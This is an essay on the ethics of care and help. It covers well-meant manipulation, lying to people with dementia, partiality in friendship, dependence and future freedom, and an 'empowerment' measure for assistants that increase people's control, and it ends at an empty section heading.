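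Suppose a host notices that one of her guests is standing alone and looks miserable. She asks him to help her carry the salad, then leaves him next to someone he will like. She doesn't need the help, but telling him her real reason would mortify him and defeat her purpose. Buss thinks that manipulation and deception are often benign, and that winning someone's love may even require some of either.

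Cohen seems right about cases like these, and they count against the idea that helpers should always explain their reasons. The host pays close attention to her guest. She hides her reason to spare him embarrassment, and he can put down the salad and leave whenever he likes. But a philosopher who uses "manipulation" only for objectionable influence could agree that the host does nothing wrong and deny that she is manipulating him, so the disagreement is partly about the word. Cohen's examples also involve small stakes, and they don't show that the mother who is now afraid of burglars has no reason to complain.

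*On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a philosophical paper about well-meant manipulation, takes nearly the opposite view. It discusses the film *Amélie*, whose heroine secretly arranges other people's happiness by engineering a love affair and convincing a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to come back. The paper argues that love and pleasure are good for a person only if she is willing to have them, and that she may be willing to have them in some ways but not others. A man looking for love may not want his friends to seat him next to a carefully chosen stranger. If he doesn't, the paper says, their scheme can't benefit him.

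This explains why Amélie's neighbours might resent her even though she made them happy. It also allows for surprise parties, where the organisers can presume that the person would approve. But it is too strong as a general claim about benefit. If someone tricks a man into taking antibiotics he has refused, and the drugs cure his pneumonia, he has benefited from them. He can be angry about how he was treated and still accept that the drugs helped him.

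### Whose reasons?

Another objection is that the word "reasons" is too vague to build a theory on. Noggle asks in his entry which reasons a manipulator is supposed to interfere with, since philosophers distinguish objective from subjective reasons, and moral reasons from reasons of self-interest.

In an example Klenk borrows, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. He keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk uses the case to show that manipulation needn't be hidden, because a guilt trip can be obvious. If Mike really will be sick with fear, that may give Janice a moral reason to stay home, because she cares about her parents. But it isn't evidence that New York is dangerous, and it has little to do with whether the trip would be good for her.

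We can partly answer this by asking whether the helper accepts the reason he gives. Dowding has proposed this as a condition of honest persuasion in politics. Suppose a woman's father believes in horoscopes, and she gets him to agree to a hip operation by telling him that the stars favour it. This is a good reason by his standards, but she thinks it's nonsense. If she had told him he would be able to walk to the allotment again, she would have given him a reason they both accept. By the same test, Mike does better if he admits that his fear is his own problem and tells Janice what he actually knows about crime in New York.

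This doesn't help when the helper and the person disagree about what is worth wanting. Mike may sincerely believe that a daughter should never worry her parents. Helpers in his position can also treat disagreement as a sign that the other person has been manipulated. The encyclopedia entry reports Sarah Skwire's criticism of two economists who wrote a book about manipulative selling. She accuses them of assuming that poorer people must have been manipulated whenever they bought things the economists wouldn't have bought. Irving could make the same mistake about Tonya if he took her wish to go back as proof that her partner was controlling her. He would need other evidence, such as the partner's threats or his cutting her off from her sister.

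### Can beneficial manipulation be care?

Manipulation can be an act of care. A manipulator may be concerned for someone for her own sake, understand her situation and do her good. Nothing in the meaning of "care" rules this out, and it would be strange to say that Irving doesn't care about Tonya because he lied to keep her safe. Carlos, by contrast, wants to please Lucinda only for what he can get from her, so his compliment wouldn't be an act of care even if it made her happy.

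Even when manipulation helps someone, it is usually worse care than an honest attempt would have been. A person's situation includes how they want others to treat them, and most adults want to know why they are doing what they do. A helper who hides her reasons ignores that wish and loses the chance to hear that her reasons are wrong. The helper has the strongest excuse when the person can't respond to reasons in time, the danger is serious, and the result is something the person already wants by their own standards. She needs much less of an excuse when the stakes are low, such as a guest's comfort at a party.

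Ana's friend has none of these excuses for inventing the dead cousin. Ana is frightened, but she can understand what a hard lump might mean, and she doesn't have to decide within the hour. The friend cares about Ana, and the story may save Ana's life, but the friend should still have started by talking to her about the lump.

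## Comforting falsehoods in dementia care and friendship

Ana's friend could have told her the truth about the lump, and Ana would have remembered it the next day, but someone with dementia may forget an explanation within minutes. Suppose a woman with dementia keeps asking where her husband is. He died years ago, and whenever somebody tells her so, she grieves as if for the first time. A carer who says he is at work seems kinder than one who tells her again that he is dead, so the case is a serious test for the view that good care depends on truth.

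### Five answers to the same question

The Mental Health Foundation, a British charity, ran an inquiry into such cases between 2014 and 2016. Its panel of 21 included two people with dementia and two family carers. In *What is Truth?*, Kirtley and Williamson (2016) describe five ways to answer a care home resident, whom they call Nora, when she asks for her dead husband, John.

Staff can tell Nora the whole truth. In the case the panel heard about, they took her to her room and talked her through John's life with photographs, ending with his beautiful funeral. She grieved but was also relieved, because she could stop searching for him.

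Carers can look for another meaning in the question. They might ask Nora how she and John met, and find out whether she wants John himself or something she associates with him, such as a hug or a chat about the children.

A carer can also distract her by saying she isn't sure where John is and offering to show her the new tulips. This works best if Nora loves gardens, and it leaves the cause of her distress for later. (The carer is of course quite sure where John is, so even this answer contains a small untruth.)

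If Nora asks whether John is still at work, a carer can go along with her by replying that this makes sense, since it's only half past two. The carer can also lie, for example by telling Nora that John is at work when she accuses another resident of hiding him.

The panel reserved the word "lie" for a blatant untruth that the carer introduces. This distinction seems to matter little, since Nora ends up believing that John is at work in both of the last two cases. Still, a carer who only goes along with Nora's story is less likely to invent details that Nora will later rely on, such as a time John will be home.

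The panel advised starting as close to the whole truth as possible and moving away from it only to avoid unnecessary distress. It accepted lies only in extreme circumstances, to prevent physical or psychological harm. It also thought some distress is necessary, because people with dementia are adults entitled to grieve and be disappointed. If the truth upset Nora badly last month, carers should still be willing to try it again, since her memory or understanding may have changed.

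### How often staff lie

Almost all dementia care staff seem to have lied to the people they look after. Hughes (2021), in *Truthfulness and the person living with dementia*, cites a 2006 survey by Ian James and colleagues in which 96% of nurses and care staff had done so. The figure doesn't show how often they lied. James's team responded with 12 guidelines. Under those in *Guidelines on therapeutic lying*, homes should record when staff should not lie, for each resident if necessary, and teach staff other strategies.

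Some doctors also lie to patients. In *Therapeutic lying in dementia care* (2013), Culley and colleagues report that 20 of the 29 psychiatrists who answered their survey had lied to someone who lacked capacity because they thought it was in the person's best interests. Only 38% of those approached replied, and psychiatrists who disapproved of the subject may have chosen not to.

Surveys also miss lies that people don't notice themselves telling. Murray, Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies*, avoided this problem by observing staff directly. The lead researcher worked as a nurse on two wards in north-east England for people with moderate to severe dementia. In 338 hours she recorded 250 untruths by 63 members of staff. She counted anything short of the whole truth, so the total includes calling a patient "pet" and joking that the women in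 the lounge were young ladies. But blatant lies were the largest category, and none of them was in a care plan.

Staff often say they lie to calm people down. According to *Therapeutic lying*, a survey of Brazilian speech and language therapists, they also lie to get patients to eat, take their medicine, participate in therapy or stay in the building. On the English wards, some lies had hardly any purpose. A pharmacist told a patient who was asking for help that he'd be back in two minutes, then left the ward.

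### Does the truth do harm?

Hughes worked with people with dementia for 25 years. He can't recall a case exactly like the standard example, in which staff have to lie for a long time to spare someone repeated grief, but he remembers three other cases.

In the first, a man went into a care home because his wife was ill, and she died in hospital soon afterwards. His sons insisted that nobody tell him. He became agitated and then violent, and doctors gave him psychotropic drugs. When a member of staff told him anyway, he was very upset, but the agitation went away. He attended a small memorial for his wife and came off the drugs.

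In the second, a son dreaded telling his mother that her husband had died. When he told her, she seemed fine and went on looking happily at photographs of her husband without comment.

The third is closest to Nora's case. A woman had lost her husband and her son in quick succession, and each time she heard about their deaths, she was as upset as the first time. Her carers kept telling her the truth. It became easier over time, and she was grateful. Years later, when her dementia was worse, she mentioned her husband, stopped, and remembered for herself that he and her son were dead. She was sad but not overwhelmed.

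These are one doctor's memories, and he might not have heard about the cases where honesty went badly. Kato, Nakazawa and colleagues (2023), in *Disclosure of Spousal Death to Patients with Dementia*, surveyed 508 care managers in Japan, who plan older people's care. Of those who had disclosed a spouse's death to someone with dementia, about 18% had seen behaviour or other symptoms worsen afterwards, and 26% had seen depression worsen. These are percentages of managers, so a manager who had told ten people and seen depression worsen in one would count towards the 26%. The survey had no question about whether disclosure had ever helped. About 83% of the managers favoured disclosure, but of those who favoured it and had faced the situation, 44% had disclosed the death in half of their cases or fewer.

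How staff tell the truth also matters. A researcher who studied video recordings of hospital wards writes in Aged Care Insite that patients don't usually agree when staff confront them, for instance by telling someone who thinks she is at home that she's in hospital. Sitting with Nora and her photographs is a way of being honest without confronting her.

Responding to the feeling behind the question has been tested more formally, but only a little. Validation therapy uses techniques based on accepting the other person's reality. *What do Cochrane systematic reviews say about non-pharmacological interventions* summarises a 2003 review of three randomised trials with 116 participants. After six weeks, one trial found better behaviour with validation therapy than with usual care. After a year, another found less depression than with ordinary social contact. There were no other significant differences.

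The evidence for lying is weaker still. Murray and colleagues found that lies went well when staff were warm and wanted to meet the patient's needs, and often failed when staff just wanted to finish the medication round. But the same observer judged both the motive and the result, and she could easily have seen more warmth in exchanges that ended well. Nobody in these studies compared patients who heard a true answer with similar patients who heard a false answer to the same question, so we don't know which would leave Nora better off after a month.

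### What people with dementia think

People with dementia disagree about whether carers should lie to them. Casey, Lynch and colleagues, in *Telling ‘a good’ or ‘white lie’*, held focus groups in Ireland with 14 people who had memory problems and 18 unpaid carers. Some of the people with memory problems said at first that lying was never acceptable, but softened when they thought about someone suffering over a death she would soon forget again. They accepted a "small lie" to prevent distress if the person telling it knew them well, but never if the person being lied to was likely to realise. Day, James and colleagues (2011), in *Do people with dementia find lies and deception in dementia care acceptable?*, also found that people with dementia accepted lies in their best interests, depending partly on the carer's motive and on whether the person was aware of the lie.

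The idea that people might lie to them also made some in Casey's groups feel more vulnerable and afraid of losing even more control over their lives. This fear affects people who are still well enough to know what may happen later, so a policy of lying can harm them long before anyone lies to them.

Kirtley and Williamson suggest asking people early on how they want carers to handle the truth. That would be better than guessing. But Nora might have asked for complete honesty before she knew what it was like to hear the news every afternoon, so her earlier wishes could conflict with her present distress, as Margo's did.

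### Being guided by the truth and telling it

The claim that care must be truthful combines two demands: the truth about the person should guide what the carer does, and the carer should tell the person the truth. A carer can meet either demand without meeting the other.

Suppose a carer has known Nora for two years. She has told her the truth gently, on different days, and seen her collapse each time. She has also tried asking about John and offering the tulips. Tonight Nora is frantic, and the carer tells her that John is working late. The carer bases this lie on Nora's actual state, and would have answered differently if Nora had been clear-headed or had only wanted company.

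On one of the English wards, a patient was shouting for bread. A healthcare assistant said it was in the fridge, left to get it, came back through another door and sat down in a different chair. The patient had stopped shouting. Murray and colleagues call this lie effective, but it did not feed the patient if he was hungry. The assistant needed to know only what would make him stop shouting, so the lie fails both demands.

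Someone can also tell the truth without being guided by it. A nurse who says "He's dead, Nora" in the same flat voice every time, because the policy is to be honest, isn't responding to Nora at all.

Looking into the facts often makes a lie unnecessary. Kirtley and Williamson describe a woman who refused to get out of bed and heard the voices of gangsters. Staff wanted to have her detained under mental health law. Her family explained that youths who sold drugs in the flat above had once burned her out of her home. The staff had been gathering outside her door to discuss how to wash her, which must have sounded much like the gang. They started going in one at a time and sitting with her first, which didn't require them to agree that there were gangsters or argue with her about them. Eventually the voices diminished and she came off her medication.

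So Nora's case doesn't refute the first demand. The lie seems kind only because we assume the carer understands Nora's condition. If we learned that Nora could have coped with the truth, or that John was alive and in hospital, the lie would no longer look like good care. The case does count against the second demand, at least as a rule without exceptions.

### What is still wrong with the lie

Hughes argues that some false statements to people with dementia needn't count as simple lies. In his view, if a carer says "He'll be here tomorrow" to calm someone, the words function as reassurance. He calls this "conforming to the reality", because the carer forms a reality together with the person. He would allow it only in extreme circumstances, after other approaches have failed, and he thinks the carer should still feel uneasy.

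The unease makes more sense if we admit that the carer has lied. The words calm Nora only because she believes that John is coming, so the carer comforts her by deceiving her. A good motive can excuse the lie, but it is still a lie. Irving also lied, to keep Tonya safe, and he may have been right to.

Hugo Grotius, a seventeenth-century jurist whom Hughes discusses, thought that lying wrongs people by violating their liberty of judgment. He concluded that lying can't wrong young children or the insane in this way, because they don't have that liberty. This doesn't fit Nora well, because she may be unable to manage her money but still able to mourn her husband, and she may be able to mourn him in the morning but not at night. The man in Hughes's first case needed to know that his wife was dead, even though he had moderate to severe dementia.

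The lie also fails to give Nora what she wants, which is John himself and not the belief that he is on his way, just as the deceived businessman wanted his family's love. The truth can't give her John either, so this objection is weaker than it was for the businessman, but the truth could give her the chance to mourn him.

The strongest objection is that a lie makes it harder to find out whether it is still needed. The sons in Hughes's first case were sure that the truth would hurt their father, and as long as everyone obeyed them, nobody could find out if they were wrong. If the woman who eventually remembered the deaths had heard every day that her husband was at work, nobody would have learned that she could bear to know. So a carer who starts with an accurate picture of Nora can lose it over time by lying to her.

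Lying to a person with dementia can also affect staff and relatives. *Care That Matters*, a study of nursing home care, describes a resident who was getting ready to leave the home and asked where her husband was. A staff member told her that he was at the cottage with their son, though her husband had died several years earlier. Staff said they felt forced to keep lying when families hid the truth. One daughter told the Mental Health Foundation's panel that always going along with her mother's beliefs was the only way to keep her mother calm, but that "all of your life becomes untrue" and that it had badly damaged her own mental health.

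The carer may still have been right not to tell Nora the truth that evening. But these points give her reasons to tell her colleagues what she told Nora, to try something more honest when Nora is calmer, and not to let the lie become a habit.

### Do good friends think too well of each other?

Nora's carer knows the truth and hides it, but some philosophers think that friendship can require actually believing better of a friend than the evidence supports. If they are right, a good friend would sometimes have a less accurate picture of the person than a stranger would, which casts doubt on even the demand that truth should guide care.

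In "Friendship and Belief" (2004), Simon Keller imagines that Rebecca is nervous about reading her poetry at a café and asks her friend Eric to come. Eric has never read her poems, but he knows that the poetry at this café is usually poor. A stranger who knew this would expect Rebecca's to be poor too. Keller thinks a good friend would be inclined to expect something better, even without evidence.

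Sarah Stroud makes a similar case about character in "Epistemic Partiality in Friendship" (2006). Suppose you hear that your friend Tom has taken money from the tennis club's account. Stroud thinks a good friend would question the story more closely than a stranger would, look harder for an innocent explanation, and be slower to conclude that Tom was dishonest even if he did take the money. This affects what you believe about Tom, not just whether you keep quiet or defend him in public. Friendship rests partly on a good opinion of the friend's character, so if you dropped that opinion at the first rumour, Tom could reasonably doubt that you had been a good friend.

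Nomy Arpaly and Anna Brinkerhoff reply in "Why Epistemic Partiality Is Overrated" (2018) that there is no duty to overestimate friends. They argue that if only evidence can give us reasons for belief, Tom's friendship can't give you a reason to believe he is innocent. They think people mistake a common effect of friendship for a part of it. Being fond of someone tends to make us overrate them, so when Eric calmly expects Rebecca's poetry to be bad, we may suspect that he isn't very fond of her, though he could be fond of her and still be clear-sighted.

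Others doubt that the friend is going against the evidence at all. In "Partiality and Prejudice in Trusting" (2014), Katherine Hawley examines why it is often reasonable to trust our friends. If you have known Tom for 20 years and seen him return a lost wallet, you have evidence that someone who has only heard the rumour lacks. Sanford Goldberg argues in "Against Epistemic Partiality in Friendship" (2019) that valuing a friendship gives us ordinary reasons to behave as Stroud describes. You have a reason to hear Tom's side before you make up your mind, because a false accusation could seriously harm you both. And if Tom values the friendship too, he has a reason to be honest with you, which makes his word better evidence.

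These replies explain most of what seems admirable about the loyal friend, but they don't justify everything she might do. Suppose she stops investigating once she finds an innocent explanation, but would have continued if she had found a guilty one. Each step might look reasonable, yet she would probably clear Tom whatever he had done. If he took the money because he gambles, he needs a friend who can find that out, and she can ask to see the bank statements while still being slow to condemn him.

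Eric doesn't need to predict that the poems will be good either. He can go because Rebecca asked him to, listen for what is good in them, and be ready for them to be better than he feared. If she later asks whether to leave her job to write, she will need to know what he really thought.

### What couples see in each other

In "The Benefits of Positive Illusions" (1996), Sandra Murray, John Holmes and Dale Griffin asked dating and married couples to rate themselves, their partners and an ideal partner on qualities such as kindness and patience. On average, people rated their partners more favourably than the partners rated themselves. These ratings reflected the rater's own self-image and ideals more than the partner's self-description. People were happier in the relationship when they idealised their partner and when their partner idealised them.

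In a second study from 1996, the three followed 121 dating couples for a year. Couples who idealised each other more at the start were more likely to stay together, and people came to see themselves more as their partners saw them. In a 2011 study, Murray and other colleagues followed newlyweds through their first three years of marriage. Satisfaction fell on average, but not among those who had idealised their spouses most at the beginning.

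These results don't prove that false beliefs make people happy. In the 1996 studies, a rating counted as an illusion if it was higher than the partner's self-rating, but a modest man may be kinder than he thinks. Couples also weren't randomly assigned to idealise each other, so a good relationship could be causing the high ratings.

People can also overrate someone and still know them well. Suppose that on a ten-point scale a man deserves 8 for kindness, 6 for patience and 3 for tidiness, and his wife gives him 9, 7 and 4. She overrates him on every trait, but she knows his relative strengths and weaknesses, and won't rely on him to tidy up. Garth Fletcher and Patrick Kerr distinguished this kind of accuracy, which they called tracking accuracy, from positive bias in a 2010 review of research on couples. The correlation for tracking accuracy was 0.47, where 1 would be perfect, while the average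 effect for positive bias was only 0.09. Partners therefore tended to be moderately accurate and slightly too generous.

Understanding a partner's particular qualities seems to matter, at least for some people. In two studies of newlyweds from 2005, Lisa Neff and Benjamin Karney found that most spouses thought their partners were wonderful overall but differed in how well they understood these qualities. Wives who understood them better gave more support and were less likely to divorce, but the researchers didn't find the same for husbands. People may also want different things at different stages of a relationship. William Swann and colleagues found in 1994 that dating people felt closest to partners who thought highly of them, while married people felt closest to spouses who saw them as they saw themselves, even when that view was unflattering.

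Generous interpretations can do harm when something is seriously wrong. James McNulty, Erin O'Mara and Karney followed 251 newlywed couples in two studies published in 2008. In marriages with minor problems, people who made excuses for their partners tended to stay happier. In more troubled marriages, making excuses was associated with steeper falls in satisfaction, apparently because the problems went unaddressed and got worse. A wife who puts her husband's bad temper down to a hard week may well be right, and kind to say so, but if he has been drinking every night since March, she would help him more by noticing the drinking.

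## Dependence and future freedom

Help can change what a person later wants and what she is able to do. Suppose Ruth's husband handled the bills for 40 years, and after his death she asks her son to take over. He could pay everything, or he could spend an hour a month teaching her until she can manage alone. Ruth would much rather he paid. If he does, in three years she probably won't be able to understand a letter from the bank, and she'll be glad she doesn't have to. If he teaches her, she may be proud of running her own affairs. Either way, she will probably be content with the help she got.

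So Ruth's son can't decide what to do from her present preferences alone, because what he does will affect them. Her present situation isn't enough either, because although she can't manage money today, whether she can in three years depends partly on him. He also has to consider her future freedom, meaning her later ability to understand, choose and act without the helper she has now.

Tools change people too. Rousse (2025) writes in *Care at the Edge of Automation* that "our inventions invent us in return" and gives the smartphone as an example. The smartphone made phone calls more convenient, but it also changed how people hear about events, find their way around and look for company.

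### Duties to people who depend on us

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the philosopher Robert Goodin argues that we have special duties to protect people whose interests are especially vulnerable to our actions and choices. In *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*, he argues that our greater duty to family, friends and clients comes from their vulnerability. He objects to the common view that it comes from our having committed ourselves to them, because we commit ourselves to only a few people. For example, almost everything that happens to a baby depends on her parents, though she never made an agreement with them.

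On this account, people are always vulnerable to particular people in particular respects. Ruth is vulnerable to her son over money and to her doctor over her heart. A helper's duty also depends on what they can do. *The Vulnerability Principle*, a blog essay on Goodin, imagines an airline passenger who stops breathing. The duty to resuscitate him falls more heavily on a passenger who has learned how than on a philosopher who hasn't.

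*Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) explains why Goodin connects dependence with exploitation. A powerful person can most easily take unfair advantage of someone when she controls something that person needs and can't get elsewhere. If Ruth's son takes over her accounts and she forgets how they work, she becomes more vulnerable to him, so he owes her more, even if he thinks he is doing her a favour.

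Goodin holds that it doesn't matter how someone came to be vulnerable. Rogers and colleagues disagree, citing Kittay's argument that the history affects who is responsible and what they should do. Kittay's argument seems right in Ruth's case. A neighbour who finds her with a pile of unpaid bills might only owe her a phone call to the bank, but a son whose help has left her unable to read the bills may owe it to her to teach her how.

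Rogers and colleagues also object that a duty to protect people doesn't adequately address their autonomy, and that protection can create new vulnerabilities, which they call pathogenic. They give the example of the Australian government's 2007 intervention in Aboriginal communities in the Northern Territory, which followed an inquiry into child sexual abuse. Among other measures, the government set aside half of people's welfare payments for food and other essentials. Even a mother who had always budgeted carefully lost control of half her payments. Rogers and colleagues think help should involve people's agency wherever possible. The government could have done this by asking families what would keep their children safe.

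### How dependent people become independent reasoners

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thinks nobody learns to reason without help. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre*, *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) describes how small children follow their desires until their parents teach them that what they want may not be best for them, now or over their whole lives. A parent who only tried to satisfy a child's preferences couldn't teach her this, because the lesson is that she can question those preferences.

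Adults still need this kind of help, and they get it from friends. If a man suddenly decides to sell his house and buy a boat, a good friend will ask him why. To answer, he has to work out what he wants and explain it so that it makes sense to someone else. He may find that he has a good reason, or that he only wants to get away from his brother. Either way, the friend has helped him reason without deciding for him.

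An independent reasoner in MacIntyre's sense therefore still needs other people. For Work / Against Work's *Dependent Rational Animals* quotes him as saying that people need both the virtues of independent reasoning and the virtues that let them acknowledge how much they depend on others. He also accepts that relationships of giving and receiving involve unequal power, which people can use to dominate others. A friend who questions every decision a man makes could leave him less able to trust his own judgment.

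### Taking over and handing back

Martin Heidegger, in *Being and Time* (1927), describes two extreme ways of helping. A helper can "leap in" for another person and deal with a matter in her place. She steps back, and afterwards she either gets the matter back finished or is rid of it altogether. Heidegger says she can become "dominated and dependent" this way, even if neither of them mentions it and she never notices. A helper can instead "leap ahead" of her, which returns the matter to her so that she can see it clearly and take it up freely.

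Heidegger uses "care" here to mean a person's concern with her own life, not affection. He thinks this concern makes her who she is, so a helper who takes it away deprives her of something even if he does the job perfectly. In *Care as the being of existence*, from a course he gave in the winter of 1925–26, he illustrates this with his own lecturing. He can awaken an understanding of the subject in his students but can't produce it for them, so they have to do the rest.

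In *Heidegger with Dewey*, Krahn points out that people often leap in out of kindness. His example is a child who signs his name to an assignment somebody else did. The assignment may be excellent, but the child will need help again next week, with harder work. Krahn concludes that it matters who deals with a concern, not just that somebody does.

Leaping in is sometimes plainly right. Ruth's son should pay the gas bill in the week of the funeral. Heidegger says that everyday life mostly falls between the two extremes. A helper also doesn't give a concern back just by dropping it. If the son hands Ruth a box of receipts and leaves, she has the problem again but is no better able to deal with it. Spivak suggests that one person can hand care over to another only if the other takes it up. A parent keeps looking after a child until she sees the child taking responsibility for herself, so the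 parent has to keep watching for a while after she stops helping.

### Catering and caring

Rousse applies these ideas to AI in *Two AI Conferences and Eight Punk Shows*, a post from June 2026. He starts from what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls enfeeblement, the gradual loss of the knowledge people need to run their own lives and society. Rousse fears that people could also lose the capacity to care. He regards caring as four skills: noticing what matters, finding words for it, committing oneself despite uncertainty, and coordinating with other people.

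Suppose a man notices that an old friend has gone quiet. He finds a way to tell her he is worried, decides to visit without knowing whether she wants him to, and arranges with her sister to take turns. An app could remind him to get in touch, write the message for him and find a free evening. His friend might be just as pleased, but he would have had less practice at doing these things himself.

In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026), Rousse calls for a shift "from catering to caring." A system that caters takes people's preferences as given and satisfies them with as little friction as possible, while one designed to support caring would help people work out what is worth preferring. He thinks people generate their values by caring about things, so if they lost the skills to do that, designers would have fewer real values to build AI systems around.

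This argument describes a risk, and we would need measurements to know whether AI systems actually weaken these skills. People also lose some skills without harm. Few of us could shoe a horse, and we don't miss it. The most important skills to keep seem to be those a person needs to notice when the help has gone wrong. If Ruth forgets how to read a bank statement, she won't know whether her son is stealing from her, whereas forgetting how to iron may just leave her with creased shirts.

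Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, finds an early depiction of catering in E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909). People live alone in small rooms where a Machine feeds, clothes and treats them at the press of a button. It meets many of their needs, but they can no longer look after each other or live without it. In Ray Bradbury's "The Veldt" (1950), a father removes a picture-painting machine from the family's automated house so his son will learn to paint. The boy complains that he doesn't want to do anything except look, listen and smell. He is sincere, but he has grown up in a house that did everything else for him.

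### A child's open future

Parents can't avoid shaping what their children want, so philosophers have asked what limits parents should observe. Joel Feinberg argued in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980) that children have some rights that adults must save for them until they grow up. A six-year-old can't yet choose a career, but her parents could already violate her right to choose one by making sure she'll never be able to.

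Feinberg discusses a 1972 US Supreme Court case in which Amish parents won the right to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The children might have been happy on the farm, but a boy who would have made a good doctor could lose most of his chance of becoming one before he was old enough to think about it.

Jenny Murdoch explains in a master's thesis that Feinberg defines the open future by the right of self-determination and the good of self-fulfilment. These can conflict. A musical girl may be more fulfilled if she practises the violin for three hours a day, but she will then have less time to find out whether she likes chemistry. The philosopher Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that parents can't keep every option open and shouldn't try, since a child who samples everything never learns what it is like to be devoted to something.

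Feinberg also noticed a puzzle in wanting the grown child to determine her own life, since her upbringing formed the self that makes those decisions. He answered that children have inclinations of their own from the start, and that good parents work with these and let the child decide more as she gets older. On this view, the father in Bradbury's story has a reason to remove the picture painter, but he should also find out whether his son would rather learn the drums.

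### Which self's preferences count?

Adults face a similar puzzle whenever a choice will change them. In "Big Decisions" (2006), Edna Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because he thought parenthood had made his friends boring. Eventually he had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. He came to approve of preferences he had disapproved of before becoming a father. Ullmann-Margalit asks how we could say whether he chose correctly.

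L. A. Paul adds in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people often can't know beforehand what the new life will be like. She imagines that you have the chance to become a vampire, and that all your friends have done it and say they love it. But becoming vampires has changed what they value, so you can't learn much from their enthusiasm about whether the life would be good by your present standards. Paul suggests asking yourself whether you want to find out what you would become.

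In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that people decide by taking a weighted average of how their past, present and future selves value each option. Here is a simplified version with only two selves and invented scores out of ten. The man's present self gives 4 to a life with children and 8 to a life without them. If he has children, his future self will give that life 9. If he doesn't, his future self will give the childless life 7. If the future self has weight *w* and the present self has weight 1 − *w*, having children scores 4(1 − *w*) + 9*w*, or 4 + 5*w*, and not having them scores 8(1 − *w*) + 7*w*, or 8 − *w*. The two scores are equal when *w* is two-thirds, so by this method he should have children only if his future self has more than two-thirds of the weight.

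The calculation shows that the man has to choose a weight, but it doesn't determine which one. Pettigrew allows the weights to differ between people, and thinks a self may deserve more weight if it has more in common with the present one. This gives some protection against a helper who wants to produce an easily satisfied future self. Ruth's son could raise her future score by making her content to be helpless, but if she now values her independence, that future self would get less weight. The same rule would be a poor guide for parents, since a newborn has little in common with the adult she will become.

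The man in Ullmann-Margalit's story can decide for himself how much his future happiness matters. His wife should not decide this for him by secretly throwing away her contraceptive pills, even if she knew that he would love the child. If an adult is able to decide for herself, a helper who expects to change her should therefore tell her about the change and let her decide whether she wants it. If Ruth hears that she may forget how to manage without her son and still wants him to take over, he has a much better reason to agree.

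### Why later gratitude proves little

Helpers often defend unwelcome help by saying that the other person will be grateful one day. This is sometimes a good defence. Christian mentions a parent who stops a child from pushing a piece of metal into an electrical socket. The grown child will surely be glad, and her gratitude doesn't depend on values her parents gave her, because almost everybody, however they were brought up, prefers not to have been electrocuted.

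Elizabeth Harman examines a harder kind of case in "'I'll Be Glad I Did It' Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires" (2009). Parents are deciding whether to have their deaf baby's hearing restored. They know that if they don't, they will come to love the child as she is and be glad they left her deaf. Harman denies that this is a good reason to leave her deaf. They would also come to love the hearing child and be glad of the operation, so they can't use their future gladness to judge which choice is better.

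Gratitude is evidence of good help only if it is more likely after good help than after bad. Suppose Ruth's son thinks there is a 50% chance that taking over the bills was good for her. Ruth would thank him 90% of the time if it was good for her and 85% of the time if it wasn't, because she is polite and has forgotten what it was like to pay them herself. When she thanks him, he should raise his estimate to about 51%.

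Her thanks would mean more if she had run her own finances for a year and then decided to give them back, because she could compare the two arrangements. It would also help to hear from people who aren't grateful. Tributes collected at a strict boarding school's reunions, for example, leave out the former pupils who can't bear to go back.

### Measuring what a person can do

If preferences are so easy to change, a helper could try to leave people with more options, without guessing which they will want. In 2005, the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a formal measure of this called "empowerment". It measures how much a person's actions can determine what happens later.

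The measure uses mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If *A* is the person's action and *S* is the outcome, then

*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*),

where *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the outcome before we know the action, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the average uncertainty that remains once we do. Empowerment is the largest value *I*(*A*; *S*) can take over all the ways she might choose her actions. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

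Suppose a woman can't walk and asks a carer to push her wheelchair to one of several rooms.

| What happens when she asks | Her empowerment |
|---|---|
| there are four rooms, and she always gets the one she asks for | log₂(4) = 2 bits |
| there are two rooms, and she always gets the one she asks for | log₂(2) = 1 bit |
| there are two rooms, and the carer takes her to the wrong one 10% of the time | about 0.53 bits |
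| there are two rooms, and the carer ignores her and tosses a coin | 0 bits |
| there is only one room | log₂(1) = 0 bits |

In the first case, if she picks each room equally often, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about where she will be, and knowing her request removes all of it. The coin-tossing carer also takes her to different rooms, but she has no control over which. If she always asks for the garden room in the first case, her empowerment is still 2 bits, because she could have asked for another room.

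The result depends on how far ahead we look. Ruth can do more this week if her son pays her bills and leaves her the afternoon free, but over three years she can probably do more if he teaches her to pay them herself.

### Assistants that try to increase people's options

Yuqing Du and colleagues built an assistant around this measure in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020). Their assistant tries to increase a person's control, so it doesn't need to know her goal. An assistant that infers her goal can get in her way if its designers left that goal off the list of possible goals. Calculating empowerment exactly takes too long in complicated settings, so the researchers trained their assistant with an approximation. In a user study, it helped people pilot a simulated lunar lander.

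Vivek Myers and colleagues extended the idea to more complex settings, including the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). Evan Ellis and colleagues then applied it to programming in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). Their assistant writes the predictable code and stops where the programmer probably has a decision to make. In a study of 18 people, participants preferred it to a standard assistant 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions.

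An assistant that leaves the decisions to the programmer seems close to what Heidegger had in mind. But the user study measured whether people liked and accepted the suggestions, not whether they could program better without them a year later.

### What the measure leaves out

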